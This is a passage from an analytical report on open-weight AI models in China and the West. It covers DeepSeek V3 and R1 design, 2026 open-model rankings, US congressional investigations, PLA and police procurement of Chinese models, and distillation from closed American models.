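Here h is the list of 7,168 numbers that represents the token inside the layer, and W₁, W₂ and W₃ are matrices that the model learns in training. The compressed list has 512 numbers. Another 64 record the token's position, making a total of 576, which is 1/57 as many as in the original design.

Meta had reduced the memory needed for each token by letting attention heads share keys and values. Llama 3.1 405B stores 2,048 numbers per token in each of its 126 layers, while DeepSeek V3 stores 576 in each of its 61. At two bytes per number, a 100,000-token document takes up about 52 gigabytes in Llama and 7 gigabytes in DeepSeek.

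DeepSeek also replaced most of the ordinary layers with mixture-of-experts layers. Each contains 256 small networks, called experts, plus one more that always runs. For each token, a router scores the 256 experts and runs the eight with the highest scores. The model therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

A router can fall into the habit of choosing the same few experts, which leaves the others poorly trained. Developers usually discourage this by adding a penalty to the training objective, but a strong penalty can make the model worse. DeepSeek relied mainly on a simpler correction. If sᵢ is the router's score for expert i, the model picks the eight experts with the highest values of

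sᵢ + bᵢ

and the training software lowers bᵢ when expert i is overloaded and raises it when the expert is underused.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations (6ND) | Memory per token of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71 billion | 15 trillion | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | 328 kB |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 73 billion | 18 trillion | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 328 kB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 516 kB |
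| DeepSeek V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 70 kB |

By this estimate, Meta used more than 11 times as many operations to train its largest Llama as DeepSeek used for V3. The companies' reported chip time fits the estimate, with 30.8 million GPU-hours for Meta and 2.8 million for DeepSeek, on slightly different Nvidia chips. DeepSeek's figure leaves out its earlier experiments.

DeepSeek V3 still shares some features with Llama, including the normalisation scheme, activation function and rotary position encoding. It also uses a mixture of experts, a design that Google researchers had already used in very large models and Mistral AI had used in Mixtral 8x7B, released in December 2023.

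Other labs then copied the design of DeepSeek's V3. Moonshot AI followed it closely in Kimi K2, released in July 2025, but increased the number of experts to 384. The French company Mistral AI used nearly the same design for Mistral Large 3 in December 2025. It trained its own weights, as the Chinese lab 01.AI had done when it used a Western design for Yi.

### R1 and its distilled versions

DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, is a version of DeepSeek V3 that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek trained it mainly with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check, such as mathematics and programming. For each problem the model writes a group of answers, and each answer receives a reward r. The training software then compares the answer with the rest of its group:

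A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If four of 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. A, which is the reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, is then about 1.7 for a correct answer and −0.6 for a wrong one. Training makes the model more likely to produce answers with a positive A. This process uses no foreign weights, because the model starts from DeepSeek V3's base version.

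DeepSeek made the smaller R1 models by fine-tuning six existing models, four from Alibaba and two from Meta, on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 of these were reasoning problems with worked solutions from DeepSeek's own models. It did no further reinforcement learning on the smaller models.

| Model DeepSeek started from | Developer | AIME 2024 score after distillation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Alibaba | 28.9 |
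| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Alibaba | 55.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Alibaba | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Alibaba | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Meta | 70.0 |

On AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the full R1 scored 79.8% and GPT-4o scored 9.3%. The distilled Qwen 32B did slightly better on AIME than a distilled Llama model more than twice its size, but the Llama model scored higher on a set of graduate-level science questions, 65.2% to 62.1%.

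Anyone who runs DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B is running Meta's weights after a fairly light adjustment. DeepSeek did not publish the average length of its examples. If it was 5,000 tokens and the model went through them twice, fine-tuning took about

6 × 70.6 billion × 8 billion ≈ 3.4 × 10²¹

operations, or roughly one for every 1,900 that Meta had used to train the model on general text. The estimate leaves out the computation DeepSeek needed to train R1 and generate the examples, which was the expensive part for DeepSeek. Meta supplied nearly all of the model's general knowledge, and DeepSeek supplied the habit of reasoning through a problem.

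DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could learn to reason without training on a larger model's outputs. It ran reinforcement learning directly on Qwen2.5-32B for more than 10,000 steps, and the model scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% after distillation from R1. This gave small developers a strong reason to train on R1's outputs or use the models distilled from it.

DeepSeek chose Llama in January 2025 because it wanted to offer models in sizes that people already used. Many developers had software and hardware set up for Llama 8B and 70B, so the choice doesn't mean that DeepSeek needed Llama. When DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, it released only one distilled version, built on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B.

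### Open models in December 2026

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot AI, is the strongest open-weight model as of December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each open model's score on the Progress Index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

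The ranking of the leading models is clearer than the size of the gaps between them. Epoch AI, a research institute that uses a different index, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. When Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several tests in its Intelligence Index in October, the gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best closed model grew from 3 points to 12. Open models did especially badly on the new scientific tasks.

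Chinese models held even more of the top places in the open-weight ranking in the summer. In June, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 led with 51 points, followed by MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 with 43 or 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). Western companies then released several stronger models within a few weeks. On 15 October, Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model. Three weeks later, the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab announced Inkling 2 Small, which has 594 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gives it a score of 31 on the new Intelligence Index, one point below the October scores of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3. The lab planned to publish the weights under Apache 2.0 after external safety tests.

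Amazon (2026) released Ergo on 1 December with a comparison of eight open-weight models. The table gives seven of them.

| Model | Developer | Briefcase-AA (Elo) | AutomationBench-AA | DeepSWE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | 1672 | 73.3 | 77.9 |
| Ergo | Amazon, US | 1615 | 70.0 | 74.2 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines Lab, US | 1527 | 45.6 | 67.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu, China | 1498 | 62.2 | 69.5 |
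| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral AI, France | 1347 | 57.8 | 59.1 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta, US | 1281 | 49.7 | 56.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia, US | 879 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

The scores for the first two tests, which cover office work, come from a public leaderboard. Amazon itself ran the third, which covers programming. Elo ratings are based on head-to-head comparisons, and on the usual scale Kimi's 57-point lead means it would win about 58% of comparisons with Ergo. Kimi also leads on eight of the nine public benchmarks in Amazon's comparison. Ergo leads on the ninth and on all three of Amazon's internal tests. Outsiders cannot check the internal tests, although Amazon says it kept their data out of Ergo's training.

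A Chinese company could still choose Ergo for its speed and lower cost. In Amazon's programming test, it took 14.3 minutes per task, compared with 21.7 for Kimi, and cost about a tenth less. Older Western models also remain in use because they are small. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) covers hosting services for six open-weight models, including four Chinese models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which came out in August 2025.

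### Western companies that use Chinese models

American companies now also build on Chinese models. In the best-known case, Anysphere, the American maker of the programming tool Cursor, released a model called Composer 2 in March 2026 without naming its base model. A user soon found a label in the software's traffic that pointed to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor then acknowledged that it had started from that model and trained it further, and an employee said that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computation used for the final model. Moonshot said that Cursor had access through a licensed hosting partner.

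As in the 2023 dispute over Yi-34B, outsiders complained that Cursor had not given credit. Unlike 01.AI, which had trained its own weights, Cursor started from Moonshot's.

Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). He called Qwen "fast and cheap", and the House Select Committee on China quoted that phrase in a letter to him. That committee and the House Committee on Homeland Security began investigating Airbnb and Anysphere in April 2026, as Jones (2026) first reported in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*.

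The committees added the delivery company DoorDash to their investigation in July. They accepted in their letter, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), that American companies might choose Chinese open-weight models because they are capable, cost less and can be customised more. But in their 50-page report of 20 November, they called the trend alarming. Smalley (2026) writes in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the three companies used the models for customer assistance, programming and taking inventory. The committees compared the risk to that of Huawei and ZTE equipment, which was slow and expensive to remove from American networks. They recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and building an American open-weight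 alternative.

The comparison with Huawei partly applies to a product such as Composer 2, whose makers would have to repeat their own training to switch to another base model. It is weaker for a company that runs Qwen unchanged, because the company can often switch models by changing a few settings and testing the results.

### How much foreign use remains

The best available measurement covers academic research. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched the full text of 21.3 million scientific papers for the names of language models. A name alone does not prove use, because "Solar" usually refers to energy and many papers mention Llama only as background. Dunivin therefore trained three classifiers to exclude ambiguous names that did not refer to a language model, mentions of models the researchers had not used themselves, and disclosures that the researchers had used AI to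 prepare the paper. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model, labelled the training passages for the first two classifiers. Dunivin checked its labels against 150 hand-coded passages for each task. The classifiers matched the labels on about nine in ten passages that they had not seen in training.

The main analysis covers papers that used only one family of models, such as Qwen or GPT. Using a single family requires a choice, whereas researchers who compare many models may include Llama only for completeness. Dunivin could identify the country of the first or last author for 48,129 of these papers, and counted a paper as Chinese if either author belonged to an institution in China.

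A statistical model then estimated the probability that a paper would use a closed model, a Chinese open-weight model or another open-weight model, adjusting for publication date and research field. Field matters because Chinese researchers publish more in fields where open models are popular. In a simpler comparison of open and closed models, papers from Chinese institutions had 2.87 times the odds of using an open model before adjusting for field and 2.13 times afterwards.

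| Estimated choice in 2026 (%) | Chinese open-weight | Other open-weight | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese institution | 37.1 | 15.0 | 47.9 |
| No apparent link to China | 9.2 | 18.5 | 72.3 |

The last column is calculated by subtraction. In 2023, the probability that a Chinese institution would choose a Chinese open-weight model was 2.2%. By 2026, foreign models made up about 29% of Chinese institutions' open-weight choices (15.0 out of 52.1). Researchers in China were less likely than those elsewhere to use a foreign open-weight model, so their preference for open models was a preference for Chinese ones.

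Across all countries, Llama's share of single-family papers fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6% in the first half of 2026, while Qwen's reached 22.0%. OpenAI's gpt-oss appeared in 0.7%. Llama was more common in papers that used several families, but the proportion that included it also fell, from 58.7% in 2024 to 41.3% in 2026.

The 15.0% figure is probably somewhat too high. Dunivin could find an author's country for only 39.5% of the Qwen papers from 2026, so the analysis leaves out most of them. Of all single-family papers from that year, 44.0% used an open-weight model, compared with 35.8% of those with a known country. If many of the missing Qwen papers came from China, as seems likely, the true share of Chinese models in China is higher and the share of foreign models is lower.

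A model's name also doesn't always show where its weights came from. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B is a Chinese release that contains American weights, and a count by model family cannot fully represent it. The corpus consists mostly of English-language papers, so it is likely to miss work such as the ChatBIT paper. Papers also lag behind practice by months and contain little about what companies, the police or the army use. The result is good evidence that Chinese academics had moved towards domestic models by early 2026, but 15.0% is not an estimate of Llama's share of all AI use in China.

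### Encoders from OpenAI, Google and Meta

Chinese labs depended on foreign weights for longer in models that handle images and sound. An image encoder needs little language ability, so a lab that wants its model to handle Chinese well has less reason to replace it. Two families of image encoder are especially common, OpenAI's CLIP and Google's SigLIP. OpenAI published CLIP in 2021 and trained it on 400 million captioned pictures, so that a picture and its caption produce similar lists of numbers. SigLIP does the same with a simpler training method. For speech, many labs use the encoder from Whisper, OpenAI's open-weight speech recogniser.

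The table follows several Chinese systems through successive versions, according to their developers' technical reports and release notes.

| System | Released | Foreign weights in the encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | November 2023 | Whisper (OpenAI) |
| Qwen2-Audio | mid-2024 | Whisper, newer version |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | March 2025 | Whisper for sound |
| Qwen3-Omni | September 2025 | None for sound; SigLIP-2 (Google) for images |
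| Qwen-VL | August 2023 | OpenCLIP, a public re-creation of CLIP |
| Qwen2-VL | September 2024 | DFN (Apple) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | January 2025 | None |
| Qwen3-VL | September 2025 | SigLIP-2 |
| DeepSeek-VL | March 2024 | SigLIP and SAM (Meta) |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | December 2024 | SigLIP |
| DeepSeek-OCR | October 2025 | CLIP and SAM |
| DeepSeek-OCR 2 | January 2026 | SAM |
| Kimi-VL | April 2025 | SigLIP |
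| HunyuanVideo | December 2024 | Llama 3 8B (Meta) and CLIP |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | November 2025 | ByT5 (Google) |

Alibaba started the encoder in all its audio models up to Qwen2.5-Omni from the weights of OpenAI's Whisper. For Qwen3-Omni, it trained its own encoder from scratch on 20 million hours of audio. OpenAI had trained the latest large version of Whisper on about five million hours, so Alibaba had little reason to keep the older encoder.

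Alibaba used foreign weights for the image encoders in its first two generations of vision-language models. It trained its own encoder for Qwen2.5-VL, then adapted Google's SigLIP-2 for Qwen3-VL. Alibaba had already built an encoder without Google's weights, so it presumably chose them for convenience or quality. A lab's use of a foreign encoder is therefore weak evidence that it could not have built its own.

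Moonshot started its image encoder, MoonViT, from Google's SigLIP and adapted it to process images at their original size. It started from SigLIP again for the image encoder in Kimi K2.5, a small part of the model on which Cursor built Composer 2.

DeepSeek-OCR, which reads scanned documents, combined Meta's SAM, an encoder of about 80 million parameters, with CLIP, an encoder of about 300 million. SAM was designed to find the outlines of objects, which is also useful for finding letters and tables on a page. In the second version, DeepSeek kept SAM for the first step but replaced CLIP with a small network whose starting weights came from Alibaba's Qwen2-0.5B.

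Tencent's HunyuanVideo contained the largest foreign component. It generates video from a written description, which a language model first turns into numbers that guide the process. Tencent had developed its own model for this step but did not publish it. In the release notes, it recommended LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, which a Chinese open-source project had built from Meta's Llama 3 and OpenAI's CLIP. The video generator has 13 billion parameters and the Llama model about 8 billion, so Llama made up more than a third of the public version. It is unclear whether Tencent's own online service ever used Llama.

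For version 1.5, Tencent replaced Llama with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL and added ByT5, a Google model that processes text byte by byte and helps the generator draw letters correctly. Alibaba's competing video model, Wan 2.1, uses another Google language model, umT5, to process descriptions. These components attract little attention because the product names don't mention them, but anyone who runs the system has to load their weights.

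### Teachers, datasets and tools

Some Chinese researchers openly train models on the output of Western open-weight models. In January 2026 a team at Alibaba's cloud division released DASD-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model. The team started from one of Alibaba's own Qwen3 models and trained it on about 448,000 examples generated by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The published dataset has "gpt-oss-120b" in its name. DeepSeek's distilled Llama was the opposite case, an American model trained on a Chinese model's output.

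Such statements seem to be rare among the leading labs. According to Alibaba's report on Qwen3, the smaller models learned from larger ones in the same family, and DeepSeek used its own reasoning models to improve V3. American companies allege that labs also used undisclosed teacher models, which technical reports cannot confirm or rule out.

Western open datasets are more common. DeepSeek's engineers used OpenWebMath, a public collection of mathematical web pages, to build the training data for DeepSeekMath in early 2024. They trained a classifier on examples from it, then used the classifier to find similar pages in Common Crawl. After several rounds they had 120 billion tokens, roughly nine times as many as OpenWebMath contains. In the same project, DeepSeek introduced the group-based reinforcement learning that it later used for R1.

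ModelBest, a Beijing start-up with ties to Tsinghua University, relied on Western data more directly. It trained its first MiniCPM language model partly on Dolma, a dataset from the American non-profit Ai2, and on C4, which Google researchers created. In 2025, it filtered Hugging Face's FineWeb dataset down to about a trillion English tokens for MiniCPM4. A lab that uses such datasets saves work on collecting and cleaning data, but it still has to pay for the whole training run.

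Software written for Llama has also outlasted Llama's popularity. Georgi Gerganov created llama.cpp in March 2023 to run Meta's first Llama models on ordinary processors, and it now runs many families of models, including Qwen. In *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, Lee, Li and Widder (2026) counted about 130 accepted contributions to llama.cpp's support for Huawei's AI chips. Versions for those chips made up 6.3% of the downloads they examined, ahead of the versions for AMD and Intel.

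## The army and police turn to DeepSeek and Qwen, 2025 and 2026

DeepSeek first appeared in Chinese military purchasing records in February 2025, a few weeks after it released R1. By late May, Haver had found more than 150 references to it in the records of the PLA and the defence industry, counting some documents more than once. In October, Reuters reported on its review of hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records. It found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that referred to DeepSeek models, and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The same month, Cheung and Lau (2025) reported in the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* that dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months had called for DeepSeek-based tools.

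Some of the institutions that now favour DeepSeek had worked with Llama a year or two earlier. According to Cheung and Lau, experts at AVIC's Chengdu Aircraft Design Institute and the PLA's National University of Defense Technology have published in support of DeepSeek. The institute had taken part in the radar-jamming study with Llama 2, and the university's patent application of October 2024 had relied on two small Meta models. The change began before DeepSeek became famous. Haver notes that in September 2024 the contractor DataExa, whose platform had included Llama, applied for a patent on a way to fine-tune a military model from Qwen.

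### How researchers collect the notices

The PLA advertises many of its purchases on a public website. The site posts around 25,000 notices a day, according to Cheung and Lau, so researchers have to filter them with software. CSET's team searched for AI-related keywords and used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether each document was actually about AI, translate the documents and extract details such as prices. The researchers checked part of the model's work by hand.

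CSET has published two large studies based on this method, both covering January 2023 to December 2024. The first, by McFaul and colleagues, deals with the 2,857 contracts that the PLA awarded. The 2,090 contracts with a published price were worth $535.5 million in total, an average of about $256,000. Nearly three-quarters of the 338 repeat winners reported no state ownership, although state-owned groups and military-linked institutes held 11 of the top 15 places.

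The second study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), covers more than 9,000 PLA requests for everything from language models to robots and surveillance cameras. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was trying out prototypes. The researchers could not tell whether the PLA had adopted anything the projects produced.

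Neither study can measure the move to DeepSeek, because both end in the month DeepSeek released V3. But Probasco and colleagues mention that some of the requests named DeepSeek, which seems to conflict with Haver's finding that the earliest such record dates from February 2025. CSET may have found notices that she missed. Outsiders cannot easily check this because the documents are no longer online and CSET does not cite them individually.

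Public notices leave out classified purchases, contracts that the army offers only to invited companies, and most free downloads. A military laboratory that already has suitable computers can install Qwen or Llama without buying anything, so a notice normally appears only when a unit needs hardware or wants a contractor to build a system around the model. The army may also announce a purchase, invite bids for it and name the winner in separate documents, so counts of notices depend on which of these documents the researcher includes.

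Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company with 266 employees, won some of the PLA's largest contracts for DeepSeek-based systems. In February 2026 the army banned it from all military procurement for a year because it had submitted falsified documents in a bid, as Sun (2026) reports in *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push*. He argues that the number of contracts is a poor measure of what the PLA can do.

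### What the army asked for

The table lists dated notices that name a model. Those from 2025 come from McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026). The others come from the House committees' report of November 2026, as described by the Indian news agency IANS in *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). IANS gives no year for the May and July notices, but they are presumably from 2026.

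| Date | Models named | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | GLM (Zhipu) | Use and local adaptation on a military office network |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek "and other large models" | Cyber training facility in Anhui Province |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B | Research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document writing, analysis of flight paths and images |
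| January 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen | Servers for a command information system |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | Writing software and building AI agents |
| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Medical records and clinical decisions |
| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek | Cyber training facility |

Many of these are office tasks that any large organisation might give to a language model, but others are plainly military. McFaul and Bresnick also describe undated requests for a DeepSeek-based system to control groups of unmanned vehicles and for another to support "psychological attack" and propaganda.

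A cyber range is a closed network on which staff practise breaking into computers and defending them. The two notices for cyber ranges may belong to one project. Both list "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" as requirements, and an army unit could have advertised the same range twice. According to IANS, the House committees did not identify a real operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

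Qwen appears in three of the four notices from 2026, whereas Reuters had found it in only one tender the year before. This could mean Qwen has caught up with DeepSeek in the army, but the committees picked examples and did not publish a count.

There is some evidence that the PLA has used DeepSeek's models as well as asked for them. TRS, a Chinese software company, says it built a model for open-source intelligence from DeepSeek's models, and has reportedly supplied it to the PLA. On this basis, Haver thinks the PLA probably uses DeepSeek for intelligence work. In May 2025, a senior engineer at AVIC's Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said his team was using DeepSeek.

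Claims about weapons are harder to assess. In February 2025 NORINCO unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that can drive itself at 50 kilometres per hour and that Reuters described as "powered by DeepSeek". DeepSeek had released R1 only weeks before, and neither R1 nor V3 could process images, so other software presumably does the driving. Reuters could not establish whether all the products it had read about existed.

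Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. At about 208 scenarios per second, writing even 100 tokens about each would require DeepSeek to produce more than 20,000 tokens per second, so a conventional simulation probably did most of the computation. The comparison with people is also odd, because it implies a team assessing a new scenario every 17 seconds for two days without a break. Reuters could not verify the claim.

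### The House report and the visits to Zhipu

The House committees also wrote that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The bureau's work is thought to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company. In American intelligence reports, this phrase usually means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced but not corroborated enough for a firmer judgment.

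The visits do not show what Zhipu did for the bureau, if anything. According to IANS, the report does not describe what the visitors discussed. They could have come to buy a model, watch a demonstration, recruit staff or ask for help with a hacking tool, and some of these would be much more serious than others. The committees did not connect the visits to the October 2024 notice that named Zhipu's GLM models. According to the contents page of the report, which the House Homeland Security Committee published, the Zhipu annex is at most a page long. The contents page also lists a classified annex, which may contain more evidence.

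John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the committees' Republican chairmen, wrote the document, according to the accompanying press release, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). The military notices support their case against Chinese models, so their choice of examples deserves scrutiny. But that is not a reason to dismiss the notices, since several closely resemble ones that CSET had found independently.

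Neither Zhipu nor the Chinese government appears to have responded publicly to the report by early December. Zhipu had earlier said that its Entity List designation, for allegedly helping to modernise China's military, had no factual basis. In 2025, DeepSeek, NORINCO and the Chinese defence ministry did not answer Reuters' questions about military AI, and Alibaba did not answer questions about Qwen.

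A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. The procurement notices are not evidence of that, because a contractor can build DeepSeek's models into a military system without the company's help or knowledge, as the ChatBIT team did with Llama without Meta's. Evidence of willing support would have to show that DeepSeek had signed a contract, sent engineers or adapted a model for the army.

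### Police pilots

The evidence on police use is thinner and comes mainly from Chinese journal articles. Cheung and Lau report that police forces are trying out DeepSeek to combine case data, draft incident reports and advise officers at the scene. Researchers had similar tasks in mind for Llama in Yueqing. Most of the projects are still pilots, and Cheung and Lau cite no police tender.

They also write that police are using DeepSeek in video surveillance to recognise faces and vehicles and analyse crowd behaviour. Since V3 and R1 process only text, such a system would need another model to interpret the video, such as one of DeepSeek's smaller image models. Chinese police had been using facial recognition for years before DeepSeek existed. The language model may only summarise the results in a report or let officers search them in ordinary language.

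Cheung and Lau say that local police still rely heavily on manpower and use DeepSeek mostly for drafting documents and other basic tasks. This is plausible, but their source is a 2024 book, which is too early to describe how the police used DeepSeek in 2025.

### Why these buyers choose Chinese models

The simplest explanation is that the best open-weight models of 2025 were Chinese. They were also better at Chinese than Llama, which matters for reports, orders and police files. None of the procurement studies found a notice or a military paper that gave language quality as the reason for choosing a model, although buyers may have thought it too obvious to mention.

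According to Cheung and Lau, PLA researchers credit DeepSeek with making advanced reasoning possible on Huawei's Ascend and Kirin chips, which are less powerful than the best foreign ones. Contractors also advertise the ability to run on Chinese hardware. Shanxi 100 Trust builds its systems mainly on Huawei hardware and promotes their "domestically produced core components".

Some of the technical claims in the military papers are weak. One paper, from the National University of Defense Technology, says that DeepSeek uses about 40% less energy in training than models of GPT-4's class. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's energy use, and an army that downloads a finished model does not have to train it. According to Cheung and Lau's summary of another paper, researchers at an artillery academy call R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles and recommend the "more compact" V3, but the two models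 are the same size. At one byte per weight, either takes up 671 gigabytes and would need nine high-end GPUs to hold it, so only a much smaller model could run on a drone.

Running a model on Huawei chips is also easier than training one on them, and the army can avoid the harder task by using models that others have trained. USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress, cites industry reports that Chinese authorities pushed DeepSeek to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek reportedly ran into unstable performance, slow connections between chips and limitations in Huawei's software.

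Many military researchers still prefer Nvidia chips. Reuters found that academics at the National University of Defense Technology and seven defence-linked universities had referred to Nvidia's A100 in 35 patent applications from the previous two years. The same institutions filed 15 that cited Huawei's Ascend. Nvidia replied that small quantities of old, second-hand chips do not enable anything new. McFaul and Bresnick add that many of the models the PLA asks for, including DeepSeek's, were trained on American-designed chips, so choosing a Chinese model doesn't make the PLA independent of American technology.

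Security rules are another reason, but they favour open-weight models in general more than Chinese ones. In a 2025 paper, researchers from PLA Unit 96941, which works on military intelligence and cyber warfare, wrote that third-party models were unsuitable for classified information. They trained a domestic model to run entirely inside military networks, according to Reuters' *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). The notice of May 2026 likewise required all four model families to work on a network with no internet access. These conditions rule out ChatGPT and DeepSeek's own online service, but not Llama.

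The policy of self-reliance explains more of the preference for Chinese models. China has a national programme, *xinchuang*, to replace foreign hardware and software in sensitive organisations. McFaul and Bresnick found that many PLA notices require domestic technology, though it is not always clear whether this requirement covers the model as well as the computer. Even so, a contractor who offered Llama would take a risk for no obvious benefit, since DeepSeek was free, performed better and had the government's approval.

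Some PLA analysts have doubts about DeepSeek too. Cheung and Lau cite evaluations that found fluctuating response times, results that were hard to reproduce on a disrupted network, and tests too small to support firm conclusions. One paper warned that V3 sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Others worry that open-source software makes it easier for an enemy to find weaknesses. That concern applies at least as much to Llama, so it is not a reason to return to foreign models.

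### Foreign weights in the new systems

None of these studies reports a PLA or police notice from 2025 or 2026 that specifies Llama, Gemma, Mistral or gpt-oss. The latest Chinese military document known to mention Llama as a possible component is the Academy of Military Science's patent application of December 2024. The lack of later examples is only moderate evidence that the army has stopped using foreign models, because nobody appears to have published a systematic search for them, and searching procurement records for "DeepSeek" would miss a tender that mentions only Llama.

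One notice probably does involve Meta's weights. In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which the United States bars companies from exporting to China, to work with "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B. McFaul and Bresnick treat "DeepSeek-70B" as a DeepSeek model. But the only DeepSeek release labelled 70B was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, DeepSeek's fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.3. If the laboratory meant that model, Meta's ban on military use still applied.

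Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory between them, enough for the full R1 at one byte per weight, so the laboratory does not seem to have chosen the smaller model for lack of memory. The researchers may have wanted a model that they could adapt to their own data. Llama 70B needs about 141 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and fine-tuning all of its weights takes roughly eight times as much, which would just fit.

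Other foreign components could enter the same way. The May 2026 notice named Moonshot's Kimi family, and the image encoder in Kimi K2.5 began as Google's SigLIP. A search of procurement records for American model names would not reveal such components.

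## Training on the outputs of closed American models, 2024 to 2026

By 2026, most American complaints about Chinese dependence on foreign AI were about the distillation of closed models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT. In distillation, a lab trains its own model on another model's outputs. Chinese labs led the open-weight rankings by then, so they had little to gain from Western open weights, but the best closed American models were still a few months ahead of theirs.

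The dispute began soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, when OpenAI started raising concerns privately, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of copying American models in "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

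### Questions, answers and fine-tuning

To distil a closed model, a lab first collects questions, such as programming tasks or physics problems. It sends them to the closed model and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them. It then removes wrong or badly written answers and fine-tunes its own model on the rest. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the American open model Olmo 3, says that such datasets have contained on the order of a million questions, and that finding good questions is often the hardest part (Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*).

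In fine-tuning, the student model reads the teacher's answer one token at a time. If q(t) is the probability the student had given to the token t that the teacher wrote, training reduces the average of

−log q(t)

A student that gave the token a probability of 0.5 has an error of 0.69, and one that gave it 0.9 has an error of 0.11.

The original method, which three Google researchers described in 2015, gets more out of each token. It trains the student to match the probability p(v) that the teacher gives to every token v in the vocabulary, by reducing

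−Σ p(v) log q(v)

Suppose that the teacher, completing a medical note, gives "fever" a probability of 60%, "cough" 30% and "rash" 10%. The original method trains the student on all three probabilities. A customer of a closed model sees only the word that the model picked, because providers do not expose the probabilities, as Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. Anyone who has the teacher's weights can calculate them, so a student can learn more per token from an open-weight model than from a closed model of the same quality.

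Labs also use teacher models to clean up existing text, write practice problems or grade a student model's answers. But during reinforcement learning, the student has to generate all the answers itself, which takes most of the computation.

### How it differs from downloading a model

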